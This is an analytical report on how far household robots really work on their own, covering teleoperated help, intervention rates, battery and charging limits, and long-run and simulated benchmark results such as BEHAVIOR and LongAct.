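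Takeovers are harder to judge because a few seconds of human control can matter more than the rest of the run. An operator might take control only to grip each wine glass, so the policy would control the robot for nearly the whole video while a person did all the hard steps.

A company can truthfully rule out some kinds of human help and leave others open. "Fully autonomous" normally means that nobody steered the robot, but the term gives little information about coaching and none about preparation or discarded takes. Figure's fuller statement about its kitchen video did not rule out preparation or discarded takes either.

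### 1X's NEO

NEO is a soft-bodied walking humanoid from the Californian company 1X, which began taking orders in October 2025. Early buyers can purchase it for $20,000, with priority delivery in 2026 (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). Customers can also pay $499 a month for a robot that ships later. The monthly plan has a six-month minimum (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X plans to deliver mainly within the United States in 2026 and to expand to other countries from 2027.

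1X's order page, *NEO*, lists a refundable deposit of $200. The company took 10,000 preorders in five days, or $2 million in deposits at that rate, for robots worth up to $200 million. The preorders show strong interest, but many of those customers could still back out.

1X promises that its NEO robot will have "basic autonomy" on arrival. Jang and colleagues give the examples of opening the door to guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. For a chore that NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, whom the company calls an Expert. The operators wear Quest 3 virtual-reality headsets to control the robot, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Owners can also control their own NEO remotely with the app and a headset.

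According to Merritt, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it before the launch. Road to VR lists fetching a bottle of water from the fridge among the chores that need human help, yet 1X promises a similar basic ability on arrival. NEO may have improved in the year since, but a test in which an operator did everything can't show how well the robot will work without one.

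Deliveries have been slow to start. In April 2026, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) announced that full-scale production had begun in Hayward, California. Most of the robots would go first to 1X employees for testing at home, while some customers would get theirs in 2026 and others later. On 3 November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming". In the newest demonstration it describes, a NEO head without a body picked a film and played it on a television. 1X employees have been using rejected heads like this one as smart-home controllers.

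There appear to be no published reports from paying customers yet. Evidence from employees' homes would be valuable if 1X released it, but employees know the robot's limits and may avoid asking it to do chores it does badly.

### Tau Robotics' cleaning service

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells cleaning by humanoid robots instead of selling the robots. It opened the service to selected applicants at the end of July 2026, charging $30 an hour. In ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026), Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid, so a person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI. He thought vacuuming and basic counter-wiping were working fairly well.

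Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that by December the price was the same and a person still operated each robot. The company usually sends two robots to a visit, and they arrive by minivan.

This changes how to read the list of chores that Broderick reported in September, which included taking out the trash. A finished chore is evidence that Tau's robots and operators can do it together, but it doesn't show how much the software could do alone, because Tau has not published how it divides the work between software and operators.

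Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at UC Berkeley, doubts that even this arrangement can clean a house usefully. He told ABC News that picking objects up off the floor and wiping underneath things are still hard for robots. He also pointed out that Tau's recorded videos could be sped up or filmed in a carefully arranged room. At least one video, of a robot getting out of the minivan, was sped up.

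A paid visit is a better test than a video in one respect, because the customer can see whether the counter is clean. But Tau chooses its customers and could favour tidy homes without stairs. That would be sensible for a new service, but it would also let Tau choose the test conditions in advance, as it could for a video.

### GigaAI's SeeLight S1

The SeeLight S1 is a wheeled household robot from GigaAI in Wuhan, China. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes it making breakfast in a model apartment of about 150 square metres. After a spoken request, the robot fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served the meal in under eight minutes. A second robot took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe.

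Making breakfast involves an appliance, food and several steps that depend on one another, so it is a harder demonstration than wiping a counter. But the robots had learned these chores on site, in less than a month of training, so they were tested in a familiar kitchen, unlike in Figure's 30 homes. Shen and Du do not report how many attempts the robot made or whether an operator was available to take over.

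Shen and Du also cite media reports about people who had tried robot housekeeping services, but do not specify which robots. Tidying four books could take more than five minutes, and folding one garment often took over ten. Water sometimes spilled when a robot reached for a mug.

GigaAI has announced a free trial in 100 ordinary homes, but reports differ on when it began. Shen and Du cite a report that the first 100 robots had entered household testing by early June. They also quote GigaAI's co-founder Zhu Zheng as saying the trial would open to real households in the third quarter. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) also gives the third quarter, so the earlier testing may have taken place in model apartments.

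China Daily reports that more than 2,000 people had written to GigaAI about the trial, among them a couple of 75-year-olds who struggled with cooking and cleaning. Zhu said the company would choose households to cover a variety of family structures. That would make the trial a stronger test of transfer than a service that picks easy homes. The company also planned to collect data, with the households' consent, to find faults and improve the robot.

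GigaAI does not appear to have published any results by early December. A count of finished chores would be hard to interpret without knowing how often a remote employee or a member of the household helped.

### Counting interventions

An *intervention rate* measures how often people help. Testers can calculate it in two ways:

- Interventions per task = number of interventions ÷ number of tasks attempted
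- Interventions per hour = number of interventions ÷ hours the robot spent working

A robot can have both a high completion rate and a high intervention rate. Suppose a robot loads a dishwasher 100 times, and a remote operator takes over whenever it gets stuck. In 95 cases the dishes end up in the rack and the machine starts, so the company advertises a 95% completion rate. But the operator took over once during each of 57 of those loads and once during each of the five failures, so the robot finished only 38 loads by itself.

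The robot completes 38% of loads without help and needs an average of 0.62 interventions per load. If each load takes ten minutes, the 100 loads take 16.7 hours, and a person has to intervene 3.7 times per hour, or once every 16 minutes.

Human help can raise the completion rate so much because it keeps a single failed action from ending the run. A robot that gets each of 61 kitchen actions right 98.5% of the time would finish about 40% of its runs alone (0.985⁶¹). If an operator repairs every failed action, the robot can finish every run, with an average of about 0.9 takeovers per run (61 × 0.015). A task twice as long would need twice as many takeovers, while the robot's chance of finishing it alone would fall to 16%.

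Measuring interventions per hour makes slow robots look better. A robot that takes more than ten minutes to fold a garment and needs help once per garment has fewer than six interventions per hour. A robot that folds a garment every minute and needs help with one in five has 12. The second robot is far more useful, so the number of interventions per task matters too.

Weave, which develops home robots that fold laundry, has published some measurements from paid work. Its robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, including T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers. Physical Intelligence (2026), whose models run on the robots, published Weave's account in February. Remote employees, whom Weave calls specialists, step in when a robot needs help to fold a garment presentably.

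Weave compared two versions of π0.6, both fine-tuned for folding. One version's pretraining also included Weave's data. That version needed half as many interventions per load and had 42% fewer episodes in which it missed two or more grasps in a row. This is good evidence that data from a company's own robots can reduce the need for human help. But Weave does not report how many items the robots folded or how long they worked between interventions, so readers can't calculate the number of interventions per garment or per hour.

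Weave also reports *autonomy*, defined as a percentage of total time, and found it significantly higher with π0.6 than with π0.5. Another of Physical Intelligence's partners, the order-packing company Ultra, reports 96.4% autonomy over a full shift. If Ultra uses the same definition and the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes. That could mean one long intervention or about 100 ten-second takeovers, which would be very different jobs for the operator.

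### How many robots one person can supervise

When a person controls every movement, each robot needs its own operator. Robots can share an operator if they work alone part of the time. If a robot works alone for A minutes on average and then needs help for H minutes, one operator can cover at most (A + H)/H robots. If the robots work alone 96.4% of the time, that limit is 27 robots.

The limit assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. If each of the 27 robots needed help at random 3.6% of the time, two or more would need it at once about a quarter of the time. With ten robots, this would happen about 5% of the time. Actual delays would be somewhat worse, because a waiting robot stays in the queue as new requests arrive.

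H also includes the time the operator needs to understand the situation. An operator who takes over a robot with its hand inside a cupboard first has to work out what it is holding and what it was about to do. Suppose the robot works alone for nine minutes at a time and each repair takes 15 seconds. The operator could cover up to 37 robots if every repair began immediately, but only ten if they had to look around for 45 seconds before each one.

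Waiting for human help is also more of a problem in a home than in a warehouse, where a packing robot can stand still beside a half-filled box. A household robot might be holding a full saucepan or blocking the bathroom door while it waits.

Booking sessions in advance, as 1X does, avoids some of this uncertainty and lets the company spread demand over the day, but it doesn't reduce the amount of work. If 10,000 NEO owners each booked an hour a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts, even with no gaps between sessions.

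### The case for remote help and the objections

Companies argue that remote help lets them offer a useful service before the software is ready. A customer who wants clean laundry may not care who controlled the robot. Koch told ABC News that many of Tau's first customers had never employed a cleaner or had done so only occasionally, so the service may reach people who would otherwise do the work themselves.

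Human help also produces training data. Jang and colleagues present Expert sessions as a way for NEO to learn while finishing the chore, and Ultra says that its interventions continually generate data for the next model. These corrections could plausibly help with training because, as in DAgger, they start from the robot's own mistakes. AI researcher Dave Touretzky likewise describes teleoperation as an interim strategy in *first humanoid home robot* (Touretzky, 2025).

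It is uncertain how long home robots will need human help. Weave's result shows one large improvement, but as a robot gets better, each remaining kind of failure becomes rarer, so corrections for it arrive more slowly. A robot that needs help once in 100 loads has to do 100 loads to produce one new correction. The company can collect corrections faster by putting more robots to work, but it has to pay operators until the policy improves.

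Those operators are expensive. If Tau's $30 an hour covers both robots in a typical visit, the company takes in $15 per operator hour before paying for the robots or the minivan. That is less than San Francisco's minimum wage, so Tau would lose money on operators based in the city. NEO's $499 a month would cover about 25 hours of an operator's time at an assumed cost of $20 an hour, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. Both prices make more sense if the companies are investing in data or betting that one person will soon be able to supervise many robots.

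Privacy is the most obvious objection, since the operator needs to see the room. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* quotes the Wall Street Journal's warning about "one hidden cost: your privacy". 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, accepts that the arrangement is "not for everyone". According to The Shortcut's *Neo 1X is a humanoid robot that’ll try to do the housework*, operators need the owner's permission to connect and to view training videos. The Robot Report adds that owners can mark rooms as off limits and have the robot blur people's faces.

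These protections are useful but limited. Blurring a face doesn't hide a letter on the table or a prescription in the bathroom, and a robot that can't enter the bedroom can't make the bed. Asking permission works better for a booked session than for a sudden takeover. If a glass is slipping, the operator has to connect within seconds, so the owner would need to give permission in advance without knowing when the operator will connect.

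Customers may also find it hard to tell what they are buying. Jang and colleagues list folding laundry among the chores NEO performs when the user presses a button or speaks a command, but the order page gives "Laundry" as its example of a job for Expert Mode. It describes the Expert as someone who can "remotely supervise" the robot, which could mean watching it work or moving its arms. Tau's description of its operators is clearer, although "assistance from AI" could still mean anything from keeping the robot balanced to vacuuming a whole room.

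## Battery life, charging and runs of many hours

A remote operator can help a robot that is stuck on a difficult grasp, but not one with an empty battery. A robot that does housework for hours has to ration its energy, stop at a suitable point to charge, and then resume the chore. Several companies have kept robots working for a day or longer, but always on one short job repeated many times.

### The energy budget

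Running time is usable battery energy divided by average power:

running time (hours) = usable energy (watt-hours) ÷ average power (watts)

1X lists an 842 watt-hour (Wh) battery and a four-hour running time for NEO, which implies an average of about 210 watts. The specification doesn't state what the robot does during those four hours. If housework took 350 watts, the battery would last 2.4 hours, or 2.2 hours if the robot kept a tenth of its charge in reserve. Notebookcheck lists a smaller battery, 750 Wh, for the same four hours. The larger figure may be the total capacity and the smaller the usable part, or 1X may have changed the design.

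Hardly any of this energy goes into moving household objects. Lifting a 5 kg box by one metre takes 49 joules, and NEO's battery holds about three million, enough for some 60,000 lifts if the motors wasted no energy. Real motors also use power when the robot is still. Standing with bent knees or holding a pan at arm's length takes a constant current, which heats the motors. In a simple motor, the heat grows with the square of the force, so a pan twice as heavy can produce up to four times as much heat.

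The onboard computer also uses a lot of power. NEO's is based on Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which can draw about 40 to 130 W depending on its settings. At 100 W, it would account for nearly half of NEO's 210 W average. It keeps drawing power while the robot stands still and plans its next action. Fans and pumps use more power to remove heat from the computer and the motors.

A wheeled base uses less power than legs because its wheels hold the robot up without motor power. If standing and balancing took 100 of a walking robot's 350 W, the same upper body on wheels would run for 3.4 hours on NEO's battery instead of 2.4. Wheels also make a bigger battery easier to carry. Lithium-ion packs store very roughly 200 Wh per kilogram, so doubling NEO's battery would add about four kilograms to a 30 kg robot, which its legs would have to support. In a wheeled base, the same weight sits close to the floor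 and makes the robot more stable.

Heat can stop a robot long before its battery runs out. Unitree's G1 is estimated to work for five to 15 minutes and then pause for ten, a duty cycle of 33% to 60%, however large the battery.

### Stated running times

Advertised running times are hard to compare because companies rarely specify the load. Unitree has advertised about two hours for the G1. In 2025 Figure said its Figure 03 humanoid had a 2.3 kWh battery and could run for about five hours at "peak performance". That is an average of about 460 W, more than twice NEO's. Figure 03 is much heavier, but part of the difference may be that Figure assumed harder work.

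The Chinese company AGIBOT (2026) advertises "up to eight hours of combined operating time" for the A3 Ultra, a 60 kg humanoid. According to eWeek's *China's New Humanoid Robot Isn't Showing Off* (2026), the eight hours come from two batteries and depend on the workload. If the batteries are equal, each lasts up to four hours, the same as NEO's. AGIBOT designed the A3 Ultra for public places and commercial work, and a robot that greets visitors uses its arms much less than one that makes beds. For its wheeled G2 Max, which moves heavy loads in factories, AGIBOT announced battery swapping and autonomous charging but no running time.

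None of these companies appears to have published a running time measured during housework. A company could easily measure this by having a fully charged robot do ordinary chores until it had to stop, then reporting the hours worked, the energy used and the number of chores completed.

### Charging and the duty cycle

1X describes NEO's quick charge as "6min per hour runtime". At that rate, charging for a full four hours of runtime takes 24 minutes. The charger has to put about 210 Wh into the battery every six minutes, so it needs to deliver roughly 2.1 kilowatts.

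That is more than an ordinary American wall outlet can supply, since 120 volts at 15 amps is 1.8 kW. The charger would need a bigger circuit, or a store of energy that it fills while NEO is working. 1X doesn't state whether the rate holds until the battery is full, and lithium-ion batteries usually charge more slowly towards the end. The six-minute figure also assumes the lower 210 W average. At 350 W, recharging after an hour of work would take ten minutes.

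If a robot uses power P while working and charges at power C, a battery with energy E lasts E/P hours and takes E/C hours to refill. The duty cycle is therefore

D = (E/P) ÷ (E/P + E/C) = C ÷ (C + P)

The share of time lost to charging doesn't depend on battery size, because a bigger battery makes the interruptions rarer but proportionally longer. The table applies the formula to NEO's 842 Wh battery.

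| Average power while working | Charging power | Work per charge | Charging time | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 W | 2.1 kW, as 1X's claim implies | 4 hours | 24 minutes | 91% |
| 350 W | 2.1 kW | 2.4 hours | 24 minutes | 86% |
| 350 W | 1.4 kW, within reach of an ordinary outlet | 2.4 hours | 36 minutes | 80% |
| 350 W | 0.4 kW, a slow charger | 2.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 53% |

Even the robot that uses more power could work for most of the day with a fast charger, but a slow charger would leave it idle for nearly half the time.

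### From hours to chores

If a person loads a dishwasher in ten minutes and a robot takes five times as long, a robot whose battery lasts 2.4 hours would load two dishwashers and run out of energy during the third. The person could load 14 in the same time.

Each load would use about 290 Wh, which costs only a few cents. But working slowly drains more of the battery, because the robot has to stand and run its computer for the whole 50 minutes. A policy that did the job in 25 minutes at the same average power would double the number of loads per charge.

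Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but doesn't consider speed the main obstacle to using them. A robot that works 20 hours a day can make up for being slow, and one that works while its owner is out could be five times slower without losing its value. Even with time for charging, a robot with an 80% duty cycle can work about 19 hours a day, which at a fifth of human speed equals nearly four hours of a person's work.

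The argument suits a business that is always open. Yicai Global's *DQ Deploys Robot at 24-Hour Shop on Shanghai's Nanjing West Road* describes a humanoid that prepares ice cream at its own workstation and takes about twice as long per order as a person. A home rarely has 19 hours of chores waiting, and many chores have a deadline. Laundry can take all afternoon if nobody is home, but a robot that takes 50 minutes to clear the table is in the way during the evening.

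### Stopping in the middle of a chore

Before starting a chore, a robot has to check that it has enough charge to finish, or at least to reach a safe stopping point, and then get to the charger. The dishwasher load above takes about 35% of NEO's battery, so a NEO with 30% left should charge first or plan a break.

When a robot can stop to charge depends on the chore. It can leave a dishwasher half loaded with the door closed, but it can't leave a pan on a hot stove or a tap running. It also has to put anything it is holding where it can find and reach it later.

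It then needs to keep a record of the remaining work while it charges. A written note like MEM's, such as "lower rack full, four glasses still on the table", would suit this well, but the system would have to save it and load it into the next run. After charging, the robot has to compare the note with what it sees, because someone may have added plates or started the dishwasher. The policy may also have trouble continuing, since few training demonstrations begin with a robot returning from its charger to a half-finished chore.

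1X promises that NEO will plug itself in when it needs a charge and will work through a list of chores at scheduled times. It does not promise that NEO will resume a chore interrupted by a low battery.

There are other ways to keep the work going:

| Method | Interruption | What it requires | Difficulty in a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot docks itself | The full charging time | A charger the robot can reach | The chore stays half-finished |
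| Someone swaps the battery | Probably a few minutes | A spare battery and a person or machine to fit it | The owner may be out |
| Another robot takes over | Only the handover | At least one more robot | Cost, and the second robot needs to know what the first has done |

While someone swaps its battery, a walking robot needs a second power source or a position in which it can't fall. AGIBOT's A3 Ultra supports both swapping and docking, and its two batteries might let it stay on while someone replaces one.

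Keeping one robot working at all times requires at least 1/D robots, where D is the duty cycle. At an 80% duty cycle, that is 1.25 robots, which in practice means two. A warehouse can share the spare robot among several workstations, but a household would pay another $20,000 for a second NEO to fill half-hour gaps.

### Figure's parcel run

In May 2026, Figure livestreamed a team of humanoids sorting parcels at its San Jose headquarters. Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, describes one robot placing small packages on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. Two others stood on chargers, ready to take over when the first needed power. A robot that got stuck could reset itself, and one with a fault could walk off for maintenance while another replaced it.

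Figure planned to run the robots for eight hours but kept going. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports more than 28,000 packages after 24 hours and more than 38,000 after 30, or about one every three seconds. Adcock spoke to Bloomberg on the third day, around 50 hours into the run. He said there was "absolutely no teleoperation into this", according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention*. As evidence of consistent behaviour, he pointed out that a robot raised its left hand out of the way every time it turned to fetch packages. That habit is consistent with a learned policy but doesn't rule out occasional human help.

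Three robots worked the 50 hours in shifts. If they shared the work equally, each sorted for about 17 hours and spent the other two-thirds of the time charging or waiting. The run shows that the robots can swap places many times without stopping the job, but not the highest duty cycle that one robot can manage. By Figure's own numbers, a Figure 03 runs for five hours and recharges in a little over an hour at its rated 2 kW, so two robots of that model should have been enough, with the third as a spare.

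Adcock's claim of "zero failures" seems to refer to the operation as a whole, since the robots did mishandle some packages. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one knocked off the belt. She was impressed that the run had lasted so long but thought the robots still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for a real logistics centre. Figure gave no error rate. If 1% of the first 38,000 packages had ended up the wrong way round, the belt would have kept running despite 380 mistakes.

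The belt was also a loop, so the same packages came round repeatedly. An investor who spoke to Business Insider saw the setup as a test of reliability rather than a realistic measure of warehouse speed. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the rival company Agility Robotics, said, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago," referring to Agility's Digit robots, which work for customers including Amazon.

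### Folding napkins and towels

A year earlier, the Californian start-up Dyna Robotics had run a pair of robot arms for 24 hours without human intervention. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes how the arms repeatedly took a cloth napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. They folded more than 850 napkins at 60% of human speed, with a success rate of 99.4%. Dyna Robotics itself announced a total of over 800, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported over 700. A total of 850 would mean that the arms took about 100 seconds per napkin and got about five wrong in the 24 hours.

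The arms were stationary, so the run tested neither a battery nor a moving base. Its main achievement was avoiding states from which the robot could not recover. According to Dyna, other models often got stuck in such a state after an hour or two, and a person had to intervene. Dyna credits its *reward model*, a program that scores how well the robot is doing. The policy used those scores to explore ways of recovering from errors and to produce new training data.

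The length of the run makes this claim fairly convincing. If the arms got permanently stuck once in every 100 napkins on average, they would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of folding 850 without stopping (0.99⁸⁵⁰). If they got stuck once in every 1,000, the chance would have been 43%, so the run can't rule out that rate.

Dyna's robots have since folded much more for paying customers. Aigazine reports that one folded over 200,000 towels in three months, or about 2,200 a day, at Monster Laundry, a laundromat in Sacramento. heise online says Dyna's robots normally work up to 16 hours a day. At 16 hours a day, that would be about 26 seconds per towel, roughly a quarter of the time each napkin took. Towels may need fewer folds than napkins, and the software has probably improved, but the count does not include an error rate or how often staff helped.

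At the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung, the robots folded nearly 1,600 napkins a day before a wider rollout began in August 2026, according to *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026). If one robot folded all of them, that is almost twice as many per day as in the 2025 test. A restaurant ordering more robots after watching the first ones work is better evidence that they are useful than a company's own demonstration.

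The newest run of this kind took place in an industrial laundry in France. DeGeurin reports that a robot from the start-up Gobano Robotics pulled white towels from a heap and folded them for an 18-hour shift. It succeeded 99.5% of the time at 68% of a human worker's throughput, so it did about as much as a person would in 12 hours. Gobano emphasises that the robot can notice and correct its own mistakes, and its founder, Ziad Khoury, wrote that the robots "fail sometimes, but eventually get there". The 99.5% therefore presumably includes towels folded correctly after a retry, which is reasonable for a laundry because a second attempt only takes more time.

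### What thousands of repeats test

A run of many hours can reveal problems that a four-minute clip can't. Motors and computers take time to reach their working temperature, cameras drift out of alignment, software slowly runs out of memory, and the light changes between noon and midnight. Long runs also reveal rare failures. A fault that affects one package in 10,000 would occur about four times in 38,000 packages, but almost certainly not in 20 trials.

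Parts also wear out, though over longer than two days. 1X rates the tendon drives that move NEO's joints for two million cycles at normal load but only 100,000 at three times that load. A joint that moved ten times a minute for four hours a day would reach two million cycles in a little over two years. Heavy work could shorten that considerably, but no endurance run has yet lasted long enough to test this.

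Factory deployments provide some evidence over longer periods. AGIBOT reports that its G2 robots on a tablet inspection line in Nanchang have worked for more than 64 hours, with downtime under 4%, or less than about two and a half hours. It describes the hours as both "cumulative" and "continuous", so it's unclear whether this was a single run or several shifts added together.

None of these runs is a long-horizon task. At a 99.4% success rate, Dyna's arms would make about five mistakes in 850 folds, but each mistake would affect only one napkin because each napkin was a separate job. If the 850 folds had been steps in one task, each depending on the last, and a mistake could not be undone, a robot with the same success rate would have finished the task 0.6% of the time (0.994⁸⁵⁰). The folding robots also did not need to remember what they did an hour earlier or decide what to do next.

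Dyna's newer robot, Taku, has demonstrated something closer to a long household task. It has two arms on a wheeled base and a body that folds, so it can reach into a dryer or crouch to a low shelf. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising The Rundown Robotics, describes an hour-long demonstration in which Taku took laundry from washer to shelf. It loaded and started the machines, folded towels, sorted the stacks by size and retried failed grasps. Dyna calls the video autonomous and uncut. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) adds that hotels, restaurants and laundromats already use Dyna's technology, though not necessarily Taku itself.

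Taku's hour-long demonstration tests more of what a home requires than Dyna's 24 hours of napkin folding did, because its steps depend on one another. For example, Taku can't fold a towel that is still in the washer. It can also pause its folding to deal with a dryer that has finished, which is much the same skill as leaving a chore to charge and returning to it. But this was one demonstration, with no published success rate or number of attempts. A harder test would run long enough that Taku had to recharge partway through, while the washer and dryer kept running.

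## What simulated and planning benchmarks measure

Dyna can measure how often Taku finishes its hour-long laundry task only by repeating the whole task, and someone has to prepare the clothes and towels each time. In a simulated home, software resets the room in seconds and scores each attempt automatically, so researchers can run thousands of attempts from identical starting points.

Simulated attempts are also cheap. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) ran ten attempts at each of 100 chores in about 20 hours on eight rented machines, for about $300, or 30 cents per attempt. Their software saved the state of the simulated home every 30 steps, so they could restart a failed run from just before it went wrong. Training on corrections that began from these saved states raised one policy's success rate at turning on a radio from about 50% to between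 60% and 75%.

Repeating a test many times can reveal differences between systems that a short test misses. In RoboEval, a simulated competition that ended in November 2026, the top three entries were within 0.002 points of one another after 50 attempts per task. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports that the organisers reran all three on 1,000 unpublished starting arrangements per task. The entries scored 0.988, 0.982 and 0.978, and these differences, unlike the earlier ones, were too large to be due to chance.

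### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator only approximates physical contact. It needs a value for the friction between a gripper and a glass, for example, and water on a real glass changes that value. Small physical differences can make a skill fail even within simulation. Larchenko and colleagues had a language model practise chores using a robot with a lighter base and different cameras from the one in the official test, and the practice did not transfer to the test.

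Cloth is even harder to simulate. A simulator typically represents it as a grid of connected points, which can reproduce a fold in a towel much better than it can reproduce two layers of a thin plastic bag clinging together.

Simulated sensors can be unrealistically good. In Larchenko and colleagues' tests, positions calculated from the simulated depth images were off by at most about a thousandth of a millimetre. Real depth cameras are commonly off by millimetres and often fail on glass or polished metal. Simulated motors also don't usually overheat, and simulated joints don't wear out.

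### The BEHAVIOR challenge

BEHAVIOR, a Stanford University project, is among the most ambitious simulated tests of housework. Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* describes 1,000 everyday tasks in 50 simulated environments, with more than 10,000 objects. The project's annual competition used 50 of the tasks in 2025, and the organisers added 50 more for 2026. The competition's tasks now range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal.

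The simulated robot has two arms and a wheeled base. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge website, entrants receive 20,000 demonstrations, or 200 per task, recorded by human operators controlling the simulated robot. An average demonstration lasts just under six minutes. The robot has one and a half times the average human time to complete each task, down from twice in 2025.

Each task has a list of conditions that must hold at the end, such as the food being in the fridge and the fridge door being closed. The organisers rank entries by *Q-score*, a progress score:

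Q = number of conditions met ÷ number of conditions in the goal

A completed task gets a score, Q, of 1. If a goal can be met in several ways, the robot gets the score for the one it came closest to completing. The organisers average Q over attempts and then over tasks.

As with other progress scores, tasks with the same average Q can have very different success rates. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a system called A²-MEAS averaged 0.70 both at spraying fruit trees and at tidying a bathroom. It completed the spraying in seven of ten attempts and scored 0 in the other three. It completed the tidying in only two of ten attempts, but the eight failed attempts averaged about 0.63.

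The table shows official results on test arrangements that entrants could not see in advance. The 2025 result comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and the 2026 results come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

| Entry | Tasks | Q-score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, first in 2025 | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star, first in 2026 | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
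| IF1001, second in 2026 | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber, third in 2026 | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |

The winning success rate roughly quadrupled from 2025 to 2026, and failed runs also got further. The 2025 winner's failed runs met about 16% of the conditions on average ((0.260 − 0.124) ÷ 0.876 ≈ 0.16). The 2026 winner's failed runs met 39%, by the same calculation.

The improvement also appears on the 2025 tasks, so easier new tasks do not explain it. The IF1001 team (He and colleagues) also tested its system on publicly available arrangements of the 50 tasks from 2025. The system completed 38.1%, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner on its own public test, although the newer system had less time.

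But the competition does not test robots in unfamiliar homes. It uses seven houses in all, and entrants have demonstrations of every task, so each attempt differs mainly in how the objects are arranged. Robots also do not have to understand new requests. Larchenko and colleagues' policy receives a code for one of the 100 tasks instead of an instruction in words. The team divided the tasks into 17 groups and trained an add-on to its model for each group, partly to keep the model from confusing tasks that start in the same kitchen.

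He and colleagues also calculated the success rate they would get by keeping only the best result for each arrangement from all their past evaluations, much as a lab might publish only its best takes. It was 79.5%, compared with 40.9% for the fixed system.

### Language models that control the robot

Some of the newest results come from general models with no robot-specific training. In *RoboHarness* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged a Q-score of 0.457 over one attempt at each of the 100 tasks. Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy averaged 0.392 over ten attempts at each task, even though it had trained on all the demonstrations.

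Larchenko and colleagues then let Astra practise 27 tasks before the test, with permission to reset the scene and retry difficult steps. They used Astra for 14 tasks on which their policy was weak. Its average Q-score on those tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy.

The simulation pauses while Astra decides what to do. In a real kitchen, a pan would keep heating during those pauses. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times the simulated time, and cost tens of dollars. He et al. avoided this kind of system because the official test required at least one response per second.

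In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), teams of agents made 128 practice attempts at each of six BEHAVIOR tasks, running many simulations in parallel. Practice on this scale would be difficult with a real robot. After practice, the teams' Q-scores ranged from 9% to 100%, depending on the task.

### High scores on familiar scenes

A policy can do well on a benchmark by learning its scenes and phrases. Several policies succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard version of LIBERO, the set of simulated tabletop tasks used in the research on action chunks. The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessPAI* (2026) reports that these policies' success rates fall sharply on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the scenes and tasks. π0.5 succeeded only 34.9% of the time there.

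In one example, π0.5 correctly picked up "the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin". It picked up the same bowl when told to pick up "the black bowl not between the plate and the ramekin". The original score therefore overstated how well π0.5 understood instructions.

In HarnessPAI, a coding model writes a program that checks the scene, calls the learned policy for physical actions and tests whether each step worked. The coding model revises the program after failed practice runs. This system succeeded 96.5% of the time on LIBERO-PRO. Training π0.5 on the system's successful runs raised the policy's own success rate to 73.7%, which shows that much of its earlier weakness came from its training data.

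Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark designed to make memorising scenes less useful. Each language model gets five practice attempts per task with a simulated Unitree G1. It may keep its notes and code for the ten scored attempts, but those take place in scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

### Testing the plan without the hands

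Planning benchmarks remove most of the physical problem. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongAct, a planning benchmark with 300 household tasks that average nine goals each. An agent can move, turn, and use commands such as "pick", "open" and "slice", which the simulator carries out. It also receives depth images and labels that mark the objects in view. The agent still has to work out the request, find everything and keep track of what is done. People usually need more than 500 steps per task, and AI agents often take more than 2,000.

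The best system used GPT-5 with a planner, a memory of the house and a separate critic that checked for mistakes. It met 59% of the goals, compared with 93% for people, but completed only 16% of the tasks.

If GPT-5 had a 59% chance of meeting each of nine goals independently, it would have completed less than 1% of the tasks (0.59⁹). It actually completed 16%, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. One misunderstanding, such as searching the wrong room, could plausibly spoil several goals.

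GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Zhu and colleagues did not test OpenAI's later models, so 16% may be well below what current planners can do. The system around the model also mattered. Adding the planner, memory and critic raised the share of goals met from 0.74% to 25% with a smaller version of another model, and from 6.1% to 51% with a larger version.

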